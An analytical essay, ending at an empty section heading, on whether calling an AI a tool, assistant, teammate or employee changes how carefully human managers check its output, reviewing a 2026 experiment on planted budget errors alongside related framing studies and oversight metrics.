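# Does calling an AI an assistant change how carefully people oversee it?

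## What overseeing an AI involves and what its labels say

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means monitoring an AI system, checking what it produces, and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) calls it a centrepiece of ethical guidelines and of legislation on high-risk AI. The people overseeing a system may know it as a tool, an assistant, a copilot, a teammate, or sometimes an employee. Experiments can determine whether the label affects how carefully they check, but few have tested the word "assistant" itself.

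Suppose a department head has to submit next year's budget. An AI system reads the ledger, applies growth rates and returns a 200-line draft with a short memo. Twenty of the lines are wrong. For example, the salary total leaves out two people who start in March, one software licence appears twice, and a travel figure comes from the wrong year. The department head doesn't know about these errors and has one afternoon to review the draft. She reads it, changes a few figures and signs.

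*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight such as hers into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring covers what she knows about what the system did, where it might fail, and what she could do about it. Intervention covers what she can change, which requires time and authority as well as an edit button. If she notices the missing salaries after the system has filed the budget, she has monitored it but cannot intervene. She can also be able to intervene but not to monitor, for example if she may edit every cell but cannot open the ledger.

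Oversight can have both parts and still be ineffective. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human involvement "effective" only when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) require that oversight reliably reduce the risks of using the system. Signing a draft without reading it meets neither standard. It is an example of nominal oversight, which is review that exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome or catches an error.

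Most of the other terms describe how the manager handles each line. She is a human in the loop, meaning the draft takes effect only after she approves it. When she leaves a line as the system wrote it, she relies on the system, whether or not the line is correct. Letting the short salary total stand is over-reliance. Replacing a correct rent figure with her own guess because the figure looked high is under-reliance.

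Two further terms describe possible reasons she missed an error. Perhaps she remembered approving the two March hires and saw that the total was too low to include them, but assumed the system was right. That is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Or perhaps she never looked at the salary sheet because the last three drafts had been fine. That may be complacency, which means checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. If the system got one line in ten thousand wrong and the sums were small, skipping the sheet would be sensible rather than complacent.

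Writers on the subject do not distinguish these terms very well. Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni (2026), in *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, compared ten review articles and found "over-reliance" used for both a cause and a result of bad decisions. Seven of the ten described AI as a support for human decision-makers, who keep final responsibility.

How often people accept an AI's recommendations is not a reliable measure of how carefully they oversee it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example in which an AI makes ten yes-or-no recommendations and gets seven right. A person who accepts all ten is 70% correct, and a person who overrides all ten is 30% correct. A person who accepts seven and overrides three has a 70% acceptance rate whichever three they override, but their score depends on the choice. If they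 override the AI's three mistakes, they score 100%. If they override three correct recommendations, they keep every mistake and add three more, which brings the score down to 40%.

### Word, role and formal position

People use "framing" for several different changes, and much confusion about labels comes from running them together.

The smallest change is to the label alone. The menu in the manager's software reads "budget tool" on Monday and "budget assistant" on Tuesday, while the model, the draft and the buttons stay the same. Only this kind of change is framing in the strict sense, which means changing how people describe an AI or its work without changing the work itself.

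A change in the AI's role changes who drafts, who decides or who signs. If the manager used to write the budget and have the AI check it, and now the AI writes it and she checks it, her job has changed even though the menu still reads "assistant". In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used every day and sorted the systems by role. In hospitals the AI acted as an assistant that suggested diagnoses or marked anomalies on scans, and clinicians made the final call. In banks it acted as an arbiter, because underwriting software approved or refused the loan and the banker had to explain the result to the customer. In shift scheduling, hiring and similar work it acted as a manager, and everyone came to expect staff to follow its output.

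In that study, "assistant" refers to a working arrangement. If a bank called its underwriting software an assistant, the banker would still have no say over the loan. In the interviews, workers described what they needed in each arrangement. Lee and her co-authors did not vary the label or count errors.

A firm can also give an AI system a formal position, with a human name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart under "Finance". This need not change who makes decisions, but it may suggest to a manager that the system's draft comes from someone with a post and a supervisor, and so that somebody has already taken responsibility for it. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do take it that way.

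Firms that bring in AI tend to change its name, its default settings and its place on the organization chart together. For example, a budget tool is renamed "Ana, your finance teammate", added to the chart, and set to send drafts straight to head office unless someone objects. If the manager then catches fewer errors, nobody can tell which change caused it. I think the most likely cause is the new default, which has nothing to do with the name. A test of the name's effect has to keep the document, the errors and the manager's powers the same.

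### How developers and firms describe the role

OpenAI recently provided a natural example of a label changing while the role stays the same. In an early 2025 account of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI wrote that models should help users decide for themselves "like a high-integrity human assistant". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the version of 29 October 2026 calls the model "GPT" where earlier versions had "the assistant".

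The job behind the label looks much the same. In March 2026 OpenAI described a chain of command in which models follow the Spec and then the instructions of the company, developers and users. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes and found that chain fundamentally unaltered. Under the new text, GPT should point out consequences a user may have overlooked, leave the decision to the user, and support oversight, correction and attempts to shut it down. Models do have more room for judgement than before. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that they now need to handle situations their instructions do not explicitly address.

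Anthropic still calls Claude an assistant, but it also describes a broader role. Its research page, *Alignment*, refers to "our AI assistant, Claude". *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, compares the trust the company places in the model to the trust people place in experienced senior professionals. In it, Anthropic also looks forward to Claude and its successors solving large problems "not as a tool but as a collaborative and active participant". The same document makes safety Claude's top priority, defining it as not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic also notes that the businesses that build products on Claude often do not watch its conversations as they happen, so a user in the budget manager's position may be the only person watching.

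These documents guide the training and behaviour of models. A manager with a budget to sign has probably read neither, and she sees the name her employer or software vendor chose. Employers and vendors have moved from "assistant" towards "teammate" and "employee", especially for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal on their own. Some firms now list such agents on their organisation charts. Lee and her co-authors cite Sarkar's objection to the related word "collaboration", which is that the word can imply that a system has agency when people merely absorb its decisions without helping to make them.

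### Measuring how carefully someone checks

To find out whether any of this affects checking, a researcher needs a document with a known number of errors and a record of what the reviewer marked. In the earlier budget example, 20 lines are wrong. The manager flags 12 lines, of which eight are wrong and four are correct.

Precision is the share of her flags that mark real errors: 8 / 12 = 0.67. Recall is the share of the errors present that she catches: 8 / 20 = 0.40. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

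F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.40 / (0.67 + 0.40) = 0.50

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a reviewer can't get a high score by raising only one of them. A reviewer who flagged all 200 lines would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, and an F1 of only 0.18. For the budget itself, low recall is the bigger problem, because 12 errors went to head office even though two thirds of the manager's flags were right.

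These scores don't show why she missed the wrong lines. She may have been unable to tell them from the correct ones, or she may have had doubts and let them pass. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. It assumes that every line gives the reviewer some impression of being wrong. Wrong lines give a stronger impression on average, but the two distributions overlap, so some correct lines look worse than some wrong ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer cannot tell wrong lines from correct ones. The criterion, written c, is how strong the impression has to be before she flags the line.

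Both come from two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of wrong lines she flags, which is the same thing as recall. The false-alarm rate F is the share of correct lines she flags, here 4 / 180 = 0.022. If z turns a proportion into its position on the normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

This gives the manager a d′ of 1.76 and a c of 1.13. A positive c means she is reluctant to flag. The table compares her with three invented colleagues who check the same 200 lines.

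| Reviewer | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.76 | 1.13 |
| Readier to flag | 24 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.75 | 0.62 |
| More reluctant to flag | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Worse at spotting errors | 12 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.27 |

The reluctant colleague and the colleague who is worse at spotting errors each let 16 errors through, so they would score the same in a study that reported only recall. But the reluctant colleague has the best precision of the four, while the other raises as many flags as the manager. The reluctant colleague needs encouragement to speak up, and the other needs more time, better training or access to the ledger.

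The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. In the theory, it is a ratio, calculated by multiplying the odds that a line is correct by the cost of a false alarm and dividing by the cost of a miss. In the budget, the odds are 180 to 20, or 9. If a missed error costs nine times as much as a needless query, the ratio is 1, which corresponds to a c of zero. Given her ability to spot errors, the manager should then flag about 50 lines, catching 16 of the 20 errors and querying some 34 correct lines. Her actual 12 flags would be about right only if a miss cost roughly a quarter more than a false alarm. Complacency can therefore be roughly measured, at least where someone can put a price on the mistakes.

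A label could shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. The word "employee" on the cover page doesn't by itself help the manager tell which lines are wrong, but it can change how many errors she expects. If it makes her think that one line in a hundred is wrong, when the true rate is one in ten, she will put the odds against an error in any given line at 99 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and she will want much stronger evidence before she flags anything. "Assistant" could raise or lower the number of errors she expects, since it might suggest a junior whose work needs checking or a dependable helper whose work does not.

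The basic theory treats the reviewer's impressions as given, but in an office people have to look for the evidence behind them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes monitoring as a search for cues. A manager who expects few errors may not open the ledger at all, and then she misses the evidence that would have helped her tell wrong entries from correct ones. Her sensitivity to errors also falls because she makes less effort. A label that first changes expectations could therefore end up changing both her sensitivity and her readiness to flag errors, so an experiment needs to record what reviewers opened and how long they spent as well as what they flagged.

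Researchers have begun to apply this to AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, cannot show whether a design has shifted the user's threshold for evidence. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. One varied what participants learned before they started, and the other varied how the information appeared during the task. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors. The first is more like changing a label, though telling people something about a task is a stronger treatment than renaming the software.

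The sign of c depends on what counts as the signal, so comparing studies requires checking how each one defines it. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the signal is good advice, so a negative c means a readiness to accept what the AI offers. The same readiness gives a positive c in the table above, where the signal is an error. Signal detection also requires a count of the correct items, which precision, recall and F1 do not. Correct items are easy to count in a budget, where each line is an item, but harder to count in a memo, where it is unclear whether the unit is a sentence, a claim or a number.

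### Responsibility and trust

Studies of labels often ask people how responsible they feel, which does not establish who is accountable. Felt responsibility is how far a person believes the outcome is theirs to answer for. Accountability is a fact about the organisation: who can be made to explain the outcome and bear its consequences. The manager signed, so head office will call her about the missing salaries, however responsible she feels. If a new name for the AI made her feel that the draft was partly the AI's responsibility, her felt responsibility would fall but her accountability would not change. The bankers in the study by Lee and colleagues had a different mismatch, since they had to account to customers for decisions that the software had made.

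Neither one measures checking. A person can feel wholly responsible and still miss 12 of 20 errors, because worrying doesn't give them evidence that a figure is wrong.

Ratings of trust have the same weakness, and much research uses them. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many studies treat trust and reliance as interchangeable. They define trust as a subjective attitude towards a system as a whole that builds up over time, and reliance as what a person does with a particular recommendation. Trust, they write, is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision. The manager may distrust the system and sign anyway because the budget is due at five. Or she may think highly of it and still check every salary line out of habit. Even when trust does lead people to accept more lines, a single rating of the whole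 system can't show whether they accepted the right ones. If people rate an "AI teammate" as more trustworthy than an "AI tool", that is a finding about their opinions, and researchers would still have to count the errors people caught and missed to learn whether their checking changed.

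## Managers checking identical documents from an "AI tool" and an "AI employee"

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in budgets and job descriptions, gave the same documents to several hundred managers, and counted how many errors the managers caught. The only difference was whether managers were told that an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee had drafted the documents. Emma Wiles works at Boston University. Her three co-authors work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy.

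The study is a working paper whose subtitle has changed. In the draft of 13 March 2026, the subtitle refers to evidence on "oversight and accountability". By late November it read "delegation and accountability", according to Heil's blog post *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, which has the same title as the paper. Heil reports a 17% fall in errors detected and the March draft reports 16%, but the other headline figures match. The standard errors come from the March draft because it has the full regression tables.

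### The survey and the task

The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance, whom they found through a firm that recruits professionals for research. All worked in the private sector and reviewed budgets, job descriptions or similar documents at least once a quarter. Of the respondents, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on an organisation chart or a "work chart", which shows people and AI systems side by side.

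The paper illustrates such a listing with an imaginary finance agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders, drafts approval memos and chases missing paperwork, but a human manager has to sign before the firm pays anything. According to the paper, the same software could also run as an ordinary "tool".

About a week after the survey, the researchers invited everyone back to review documents. Of the 857 people who took part, 44 failed a simple attention check, leaving 813. They had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as they could, highlighting, flagging and commenting on problems. Finance managers read budgets and HR managers read job descriptions. The State of Brand describes two of the planted errors. One budget stated that a contract would cut costs, but its spreadsheet showed them rising, and one entry-level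 job description asked for more than ten years of experience.

In their introduction, finance managers in the tool group read that "you used an AI tool" to draft the budgets and had started using it recently. The AI-employee group read that ALEX-3, "your AI employee", had drafted the budgets. ALEX-3 had joined the team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The third group read almost the same description of Alex, a human who had come from a similar job at another company.

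The main score was F1. After the timed review, managers answered two questions about escalation. The first was whether they wanted someone else to look at the documents, and nearly everyone said yes. The second offered them another reviewer with tickets at stake. Managers who accepted gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Managers who declined kept the tickets they had.

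Finally, managers divided 100 points among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leadership and "other", according to how accountable they held each for the documents. The paper calls this accountability, but in the terms used earlier it is closer to felt responsibility, because the managers' answers didn't change who could face consequences.

### The average effect and the chart firms

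Across the full sample, the label made almost no difference to checking. Managers in the tool group had an average F1 of 0.48, and the AI-employee group scored 0.003 lower, with a standard error of 0.019. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly −0.04 to +0.03, so a large average effect is unlikely, though a small one is possible. Even in the tool group, where the label was supposed to keep managers alert, they caught only 41% of the errors.

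The effects appear among managers who had said in the survey that their firm lists AI agents on a chart (a "chart firm").

| Measure | Everyone, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Chart firms, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Recall | 0.41 | −0.003 | 0.37 | −0.071 |
| Precision | 0.70 | −0.026 | 0.70 | −0.077 |
| Took the bet on another reviewer | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
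| Responsibility given to self | 59% | −1 point | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility given to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

The 16% that most accounts of the study repeat is the fall in F1 from 0.44. Recall, the share of errors caught, fell by 19% in the March draft, but these accounts usually describe the 16% as the drop in errors caught. A manager at a chart firm checking a budget with 20 wrong lines would catch about seven under the tool label and six under the employee label.

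Precision fell along with recall. If the label had only made managers more reluctant to flag errors, they should have dropped their doubtful flags and kept their surest ones, which would have raised precision. A fall in both looks more like the hypothetical colleague in the earlier table who was worse at spotting errors, and a manager who searched less would produce that pattern. However, the fall in precision is less certain than the fall in recall, and the draft doesn't report how long managers spent on each document, which would have been the obvious thing to check.

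To claim that chart firms are different, the researchers have to show that the effect there differs from the effect elsewhere, which takes more than finding an effect in one group and none in the other. The interaction estimate measures this difference. For F1 it is −0.084 with a standard error of 0.039, and an estimate this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if chart status didn't matter. The evidence is stronger for the escalation bet, where the interaction is 25 points with a standard error of 9, which chance would produce about 0.4% of the time. It is weaker for responsibility, where the interactions are about 10 points less for the manager and 7 more for the AI, and both miss the usual 5% threshold.

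The human-employee group helps separate the effect of "employee" from that of "AI employee". In chart firms, managers who thought a human had drafted the documents scored about 0.05 higher on F1 than the tool group and took the escalation bet about 14 points less often. Both figures are uncertain because the sample was so small. But both differences are in the opposite direction from the ALEX-3 results, so managers in these firms do not seem to have treated ALEX-3 as just another subordinate.

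The employee label also had no clear effect on whether managers wanted to adopt AI, learn to work with it or spend money on it rather than on new staff. Enthusiasm was already around 90% on several questions, which left little room for it to rise. But managers who read about ALEX-3 were more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, by 11 percentage points from a base of 58%.

### How much weight the subgroup can bear

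The researchers randomised the label, so the comparison between labels within chart firms is fair, but they could not randomise who worked at those firms. The experiment can therefore suggest that the label matters more to these managers, but it cannot establish that the chart is the reason.

Managers at chart firms are more likely than other managers to work for companies with more than 10,000 employees (31% against 17%) and to be middle managers rather than directors or executives (43% against 30%). They are also about twice as likely to say that their leaders present AI as a teammate. Any of these differences could make a manager respond differently to ALEX-3.

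Wiles and colleagues tested whether daily use of AI, working in the technology industry, or working for a firm with more than 1,000 employees could explain the pattern. None of them reproduced it. Managers in smaller firms shifted more responsibility to the AI, which makes firm size an unlikely explanation. But the researchers tested each factor by itself, and putting it in the same model as the chart would have been a stronger test. They also report no such test for seniority or for leaders calling AI a teammate. The second seems the most likely rival explanation, because a manager who has heard for a year that AI is a colleague might respond to ALEX-3 in the same way with or without a chart.

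The chart-firm managers also gave survey answers that seem to conflict. They were more likely than others to say that their firm presents AI as a tool (76% against 56%), as a teammate (51% against 24%) and as a way to speed up careers, but also more likely to say that their firm discourages the use of AI (18% against 9%). A huge company may well do all of these in different departments. Some respondents may also tend to say yes whatever the question. That habit wouldn't by itself create a difference between labels, but it would mean that the subgroup includes people whose firms have no AI on any chart.

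The group was also small. Only 713 of the 813 managers submitted documents that the researchers could score. If 23% of those worked at chart firms and were split evenly across the labels, each label had about 55 of them. F1 scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across managers, judging from the published standard errors. Comparing 55 managers with 55 others would then give a standard error of about 0.04, and a difference of 0.07 would fall just short of significance at the 5% level.

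The published model is more precise because it assumes that chart firms differ from other firms by the same amount in the tool group and the human-employee group. The human-employee results cast some doubt on this assumption, because F1 in that group was 0.05 higher than in the tool group for chart firms and 0.01 lower for other firms. The draft also re-runs the analysis with the human-employee group as the baseline and presents this as a further check. Changing the baseline only rewrites the same model, so every interaction comes out identical.

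It is unclear whether the researchers planned, before seeing the data, to look at chart firms. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the trial's public registration, lists error detection, escalation, sign-off confidence, preferences about governance, and attitudes to AI as primary outcomes, but does not mention splitting managers by organisation chart. The detailed analysis plan is not public. Heil writes that the split was not the primary one the researchers had registered. The March draft states that the outcomes were registered in advance, but does not state this about the split.

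This matters most for the F1 result. The draft reports four ways of dividing the sample, and each one adds a chance of finding a fluke. The crudest correction multiplies each probability by four, which raises the F1 interaction from 3% to about 12%, no longer persuasive, and escalation from 0.4% to under 2%. So the finding that chart-firm managers asked for more help from others is better supported than the finding that they checked less well themselves, although the second one made the headlines.

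The argument for splitting the results is that the term "AI employee" carries meaning only at firms that have had one. A manager who has never encountered an AI employee may find the ALEX-3 paragraph slightly silly and get on with checking the budget. This is a reasonable theory, and it would be unfair to dismiss the split as a search for any significant result. But the theory would also be easy to come up with after seeing the results, and only a new sample can show whether the difference is real.

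#### The prompts changed more than the label

Even a perfect replication would not show which feature of ALEX-3 mattered. The tool and AI-employee prompts differ in at least five ways: the word for the system, whether it has a name, how long it has been around, whether it reports to the manager, and who did the drafting. The manager is the author in "You used an AI tool" but a supervisor in "ALEX-3 has drafted." In the terms used earlier, the experiment changed the label, the described role and the formal position at once, while the task stayed the same.

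The difference in tenure makes the comparison especially hard to interpret. A manager who has just started using a tool has good reason to check its output closely. If a direct report is still on the team after six months, that suggests the work has been acceptable. A careful person could check ALEX-3's budgets less for that reason alone, and would do the same for an unnamed tool that had worked well for six months.

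The two employee prompts make a cleaner comparison because they match much more closely. Alex and ALEX-3 have the same tenure, reporting line and place on the chart, and nearly the same name. They differ in that Alex is a person and has had a previous job. In chart firms, this comparison also produced the wider gap, roughly 0.12 in F1. But because it compares an AI with a human in the same post, it doesn't show whether calling software an "employee" is worse than calling it a "tool", which is what a firm choosing between the two names wants to know.

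Managers also had to notice the label for it to affect them. When asked afterwards who had drafted the documents, 76% of the tool group answered correctly, and the share was 13 points higher in the AI-employee group. About a quarter of the tool group therefore missed the description, which would tend to shrink any difference between the groups.

### Passing the hot potato

According to Heil, the newest version of the paper calls the pattern in chart firms a "hot potato" effect. A manager checks the draft less well, asks for someone else to look at it, and then sees the outcome as less their own. Asking for another reviewer also appeals to managers because, in a line Heil quotes from the paper, it "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone".

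In Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles gave the example of a spreadsheet. People who make a mistake in one think the mistake is theirs, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to believe that Steve made it. According to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, one manager the researchers interviewed worked at a firm with an agent called Kevin, and when something went wrong people would say "Kevin made a mistake".

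The same Human Resources Director article mixes two explanations. The first is that managers trust their employer not to have assigned them a bad AI employee, so they skip some of the checking. The second, according to Wiles, is that managers don't necessarily think the work is good but feel that "it's already not my job". In The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), she speculates that they could blame the tech team, or the executives who wanted AI employees in the first place.

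The data fit the second explanation better. Managers in chart firms asked for another reviewer far more often, and their confidence about signing showed no sign of rising. Greater trust in ALEX-3 should have made them more confident and less inclined to want another reviewer.

The results for the human-employee group are hard to square with either explanation. In chart firms, managers who thought a human had written the documents took about 6 points less responsibility for them than the tool group did, compared with 9 points less for ALEX-3. Yet they checked slightly better and escalated less. If handing off responsibility were enough to make people careless, these managers should have been careless too. The authors argue that a human subordinate can be trained, disciplined or moved to another job, so a manager who blames Alex is blaming someone who can be held accountable. That may be right,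 but the experiment did not vary whether the drafter could face consequences. Some research on teams also suggests the opposite, that people take more of the blame when they work beside an AI.

#### Asking for help was often the right decision

Under the rules of the bet, a manager who had caught fewer than half the errors was right to ask for another reviewer, even though "hot potato" makes escalation sound like a dodge. The average manager in every group had caught fewer than half. The tool group asked too seldom, with only 46% taking the bet.

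The researchers measured how often each manager's decision matched their actual performance. The employee label improved the match in chart firms, with an interaction of +0.20 and a standard error of 0.09. About half of the chart-firm managers made the right decision under the tool label, compared with about two thirds under the employee label. This result is evidence against the idea that the extra requests were only a way to pass blame, but it gets almost no attention in the draft's discussion.

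Most of these managers missed more than half the errors, so nearly anything that prompted more requests would have improved the match. The better match therefore doesn't show that they had good insight into their own work. A second version of the measure, based on managers' own assessments of their work, showed no improvement, so they may have made the right decision for a bad reason.

Whether the documents ended up better or worse depends on the next reviewer, and nobody observed one. A rough estimate from the chart-firm figures can assume that the second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, the same rate as a chart-firm manager under the tool label, and that managers escalate good and bad reviews equally often.

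Under the tool label, the first manager misses 63% of the errors and escalates half the time, so the share left at the end is

0.63 × (1 − 0.50 × 0.37) = 0.51

Under the employee label, the first manager misses 70% and escalates 72% of the time:

0.70 × (1 − 0.72 × 0.37) = 0.51

The extra escalation almost exactly makes up for the weaker checking, so whether ALEX-3's documents end up with more or fewer errors than the tool's depends on how good the second reviewer is. That reviewer could plausibly be worse than assumed. If they also work at a chart firm and hear that an AI employee wrote the draft, their rate might fall to 30% too, and about 55% of ALEX-3's errors would then survive unless the document was escalated again.

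Even if the number of errors is the same under both labels, the "AI employee" label creates more work for colleagues. Under it, managers send 22 more of every 100 sets of documents to a colleague, who has to read them from the start. Fortune (2026) makes this point, which is probably the study's best-supported practical lesson, at least for firms that already list AI on an organization chart.

The paper recommends that firms assign each agent a named person responsible for its work and set minimum standards for review. Both recommendations sound sensible, but the experiment didn't test either of them.

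### What the coverage left out

Many accounts of the study presented the result for chart firms as though it applied to everyone. Fortune reported that the group whose document came from an AI employee identified fewer errors, but did not mention that this group as a whole did no worse than the tool group. The State of Brand wrote that "error detection collapsed", which overstates a fall from seven errors caught to six, out of 20.

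The authors' Harvard Business Review article seems to have encouraged this. A summary of it reposted on bubbles.town states that treating AI as human lowered review quality and reduced individual accountability, without limiting the claim to any group of managers. The summary also mentions an increase in "unnecessary escalation". The March draft supports an increase in escalation in chart firms, but "unnecessary" is hard to reconcile with the finding that the extra requests matched managers' performance better.

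Other accounts did better, though not always from the start. Human Resources Director opens by claiming that managers review less carefully as soon as they think of an AI as a coworker, and says only several paragraphs later that the label barely changed anything for most managers. Krass, writing for an MIT research initiative to which Wiles belongs, says plainly that the overall differences were not significant, but then describes the 16% as a drop in "monitoring intensity", a phrase that Success repeats. The 16% is a drop in F1, which could fall even if a manager monitored just as intensely.

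Some commentary extended the finding to untested words. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse*, from another consultancy, lists "assistant" among the terms that encourage people to think of AI as human, and passes on advice against using humanising language at work. The experiment's three labels did not include "assistant", which the researchers used in their registration as the neutral word for whatever had drafted the documents, whether tool, employee or human.

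## How a name changes what people expect a system to do

A label might affect how carefully people check a system's work by changing what they expect of the system. If a manager hears that a "teammate" drafted her budget, she may picture something that understands her department, trust the draft more and not check it against the ledger. The name first has to change what she thinks the system can do, or what kind of mind she thinks it has. That belief then has to raise her trust, and the extra trust has to change what she does with the draft. Most experiments with role labels measure beliefs or trust, but not what people do as a result.

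### Teammate, support and tool

*What's in a Name?* (Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, 2026) is the closest thing to an office test of "assistant", though the labels it studied were "teammate", "support" and "tool". It focused mainly on mind perception, or how far people attribute mental states to something, which it divided into agency (planning, reasoning and pursuing goals) and conscious experience (feelings and sensations). It also measured trust and acceptance. Acceptance meant how useful and easy to work with people thought the AI was and, in the two experiments, whether they intended to work with it.

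In the first of three studies, 751 American employees who used AI at least once a week each picked one AI from their job and rated how much they saw it as a tool, a support and a teammate. Employees who saw theirs as a teammate attributed more of a mind to it, and those who attributed more agency to it found it more useful. But the researchers didn't assign the roles, so calling an AI a teammate may be a result of these beliefs rather than their cause. For example, an employee may call an AI a teammate because it plans well.

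The second study did assign labels. The researchers asked 485 students to imagine an AI or a human joining their team, and called the newcomer either a "teammate" or a "support". On a seven-point scale, students rated the AI teammate 4.68 for agency and the AI support 4.35, a gap that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Their ratings for conscious experience, 2.73 and 2.56, did not clearly differ. Human newcomers scored close to 6 on both measures, whichever label they were given. People already know roughly what a human colleague can do, so the label adds little, but their ideas about AI are vaguer.

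In the third study, 505 students read about an AI described as either a "tool" or a "teammate". This wider contrast worked better, and students attributed more agency and conscious experience to the "teammate". They were not more willing to accept it, though. In the analysis, the label affected acceptance in two opposing ways. "Teammate" raised students' intention to work with the AI by 0.13 points through perceived agency, but lowered it by 0.35 points independently of mind perception. Perceived usefulness and ease of use showed the same pattern, with small gains through agency and larger direct losses. Because these effects offset each other, the overall difference between the groups was not significant on two of the three acceptance measures.

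The split calls for some caution because the researchers randomised the word but could not randomise how much agency each student perceived, and students who readily see agency in machines may just like AI more. They suggest that the negative part arises because "teammate" can make people feel threatened. Harris-Watson told Hoffa in *Teammate or tool?* that everyday people usually react badly to the idea of AI teammates because it makes them think about their own job security. She added that companies presumably expect the word to improve cooperation, but "research has not shown that yet".

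The paper suggests "support" or "assistant" as middle options that make an AI seem more capable than a "tool" without the risks of "teammate". This goes beyond what the experiments tested. No experiment compared "support" with "tool" directly, so the ranking of "tool", "support" and "teammate" relies on comparing separate studies, and none of the students read about an "assistant".

The students had also read the label more closely than most office workers would. The researchers dropped 391 of 876 people from the second study and 445 of 950 from the third for failing attention or comprehension checks, one of which asked who had joined the team. By contrast, many of the managers in the study by Wiles and colleagues had missed the label. Harris-Watson and her co-authors accept that framing effects may be largest in brief written scenarios. Their experiments tested how a name affects beliefs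 and how those beliefs affect trust and acceptance, but gave the students no output to check.

In an online experiment by Flathmann, McNeese and Sengupta, 778 people worked in real time with a commercial language model on a task where each side depended on the other. The researchers presented the model as a tool to some participants and as a teammate to the rest. Participants in the teammate group trusted the model significantly more and wrote to it in a more positive tone. This is better evidence than a scenario, because the label made a difference even though participants could see how well the model did. The experiment does not show whether the more trusting participants would also have accepted more wrong answers.

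The two papers disagree about whether people welcome the word "teammate". One possible reason is the job the AI does in the scenario. The third study by Harris-Watson and colleagues used only a performance-management setting, and people may feel differently about a "teammate" that helps judge staff than about one that helps them with a task. Interacting with a live model may also matter, since people who disliked the idea can quickly become more comfortable when the model is fluent and useful.

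### When people don't accept the label

A label can only change expectations if people believe it. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) asked 217 people to imagine a working day in recruitment or scientific research. About 150 of them read about working with an AI, and the rest about working with a human assistant. The scenario presented the AI as a tool or as a teammate, and changed its behavior as well as its label. The "teammate" communicated and shared the work, while the "tool" did something more mechanical.

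Even so, people in both groups saw the AI mostly as a tool. On a scale from 1 for a pure tool to 100 for a pure teammate, the tool group gave it an average of 28 and the teammate group gave it 31. The standard error of the difference was about 4 points, so a shift of about ten points is possible, but a large one is unlikely. Two separate rating scales for "tool" and "teammate" gave the same result.

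Hoffmann and colleagues then compared people by how they saw the AI instead of by what they had read. Those who saw it as a teammate reported much more team cohesion (a correlation of 0.80) and more trust (0.60). The first correlation is less impressive than it looks, because people were answering nearly the same question twice. On one scale they rated whether "the AI and I together form a social unit", and on the other whether they had a good relationship with the AI. The researchers also describe their hypotheses as exploratory, because these differ from the ones they had registered.

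*Cracking the Case Together* (2026), a study of people solving mysteries with an AI, reports a similar pattern. Participants who saw the AI as a teammate or colleague felt more cohesion and had more collaborative conversations with it. Neither result shows what would happen if an employer told everyone to say "teammate", because people who already like working with an AI may be the ones who choose the word.

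This gap between the assigned role and the perceived role may help explain why calling the system an "AI employee" made no difference, on average, to how well the managers detected errors. Many of them could have read about ALEX-3, reported correctly that an AI employee had drafted the budget, and still thought of it as software. Asking people to recall the label, as a manipulation check, would miss this, so it would be better to ask what they thought the system was.

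### Metaphors, technical terms and disclosure

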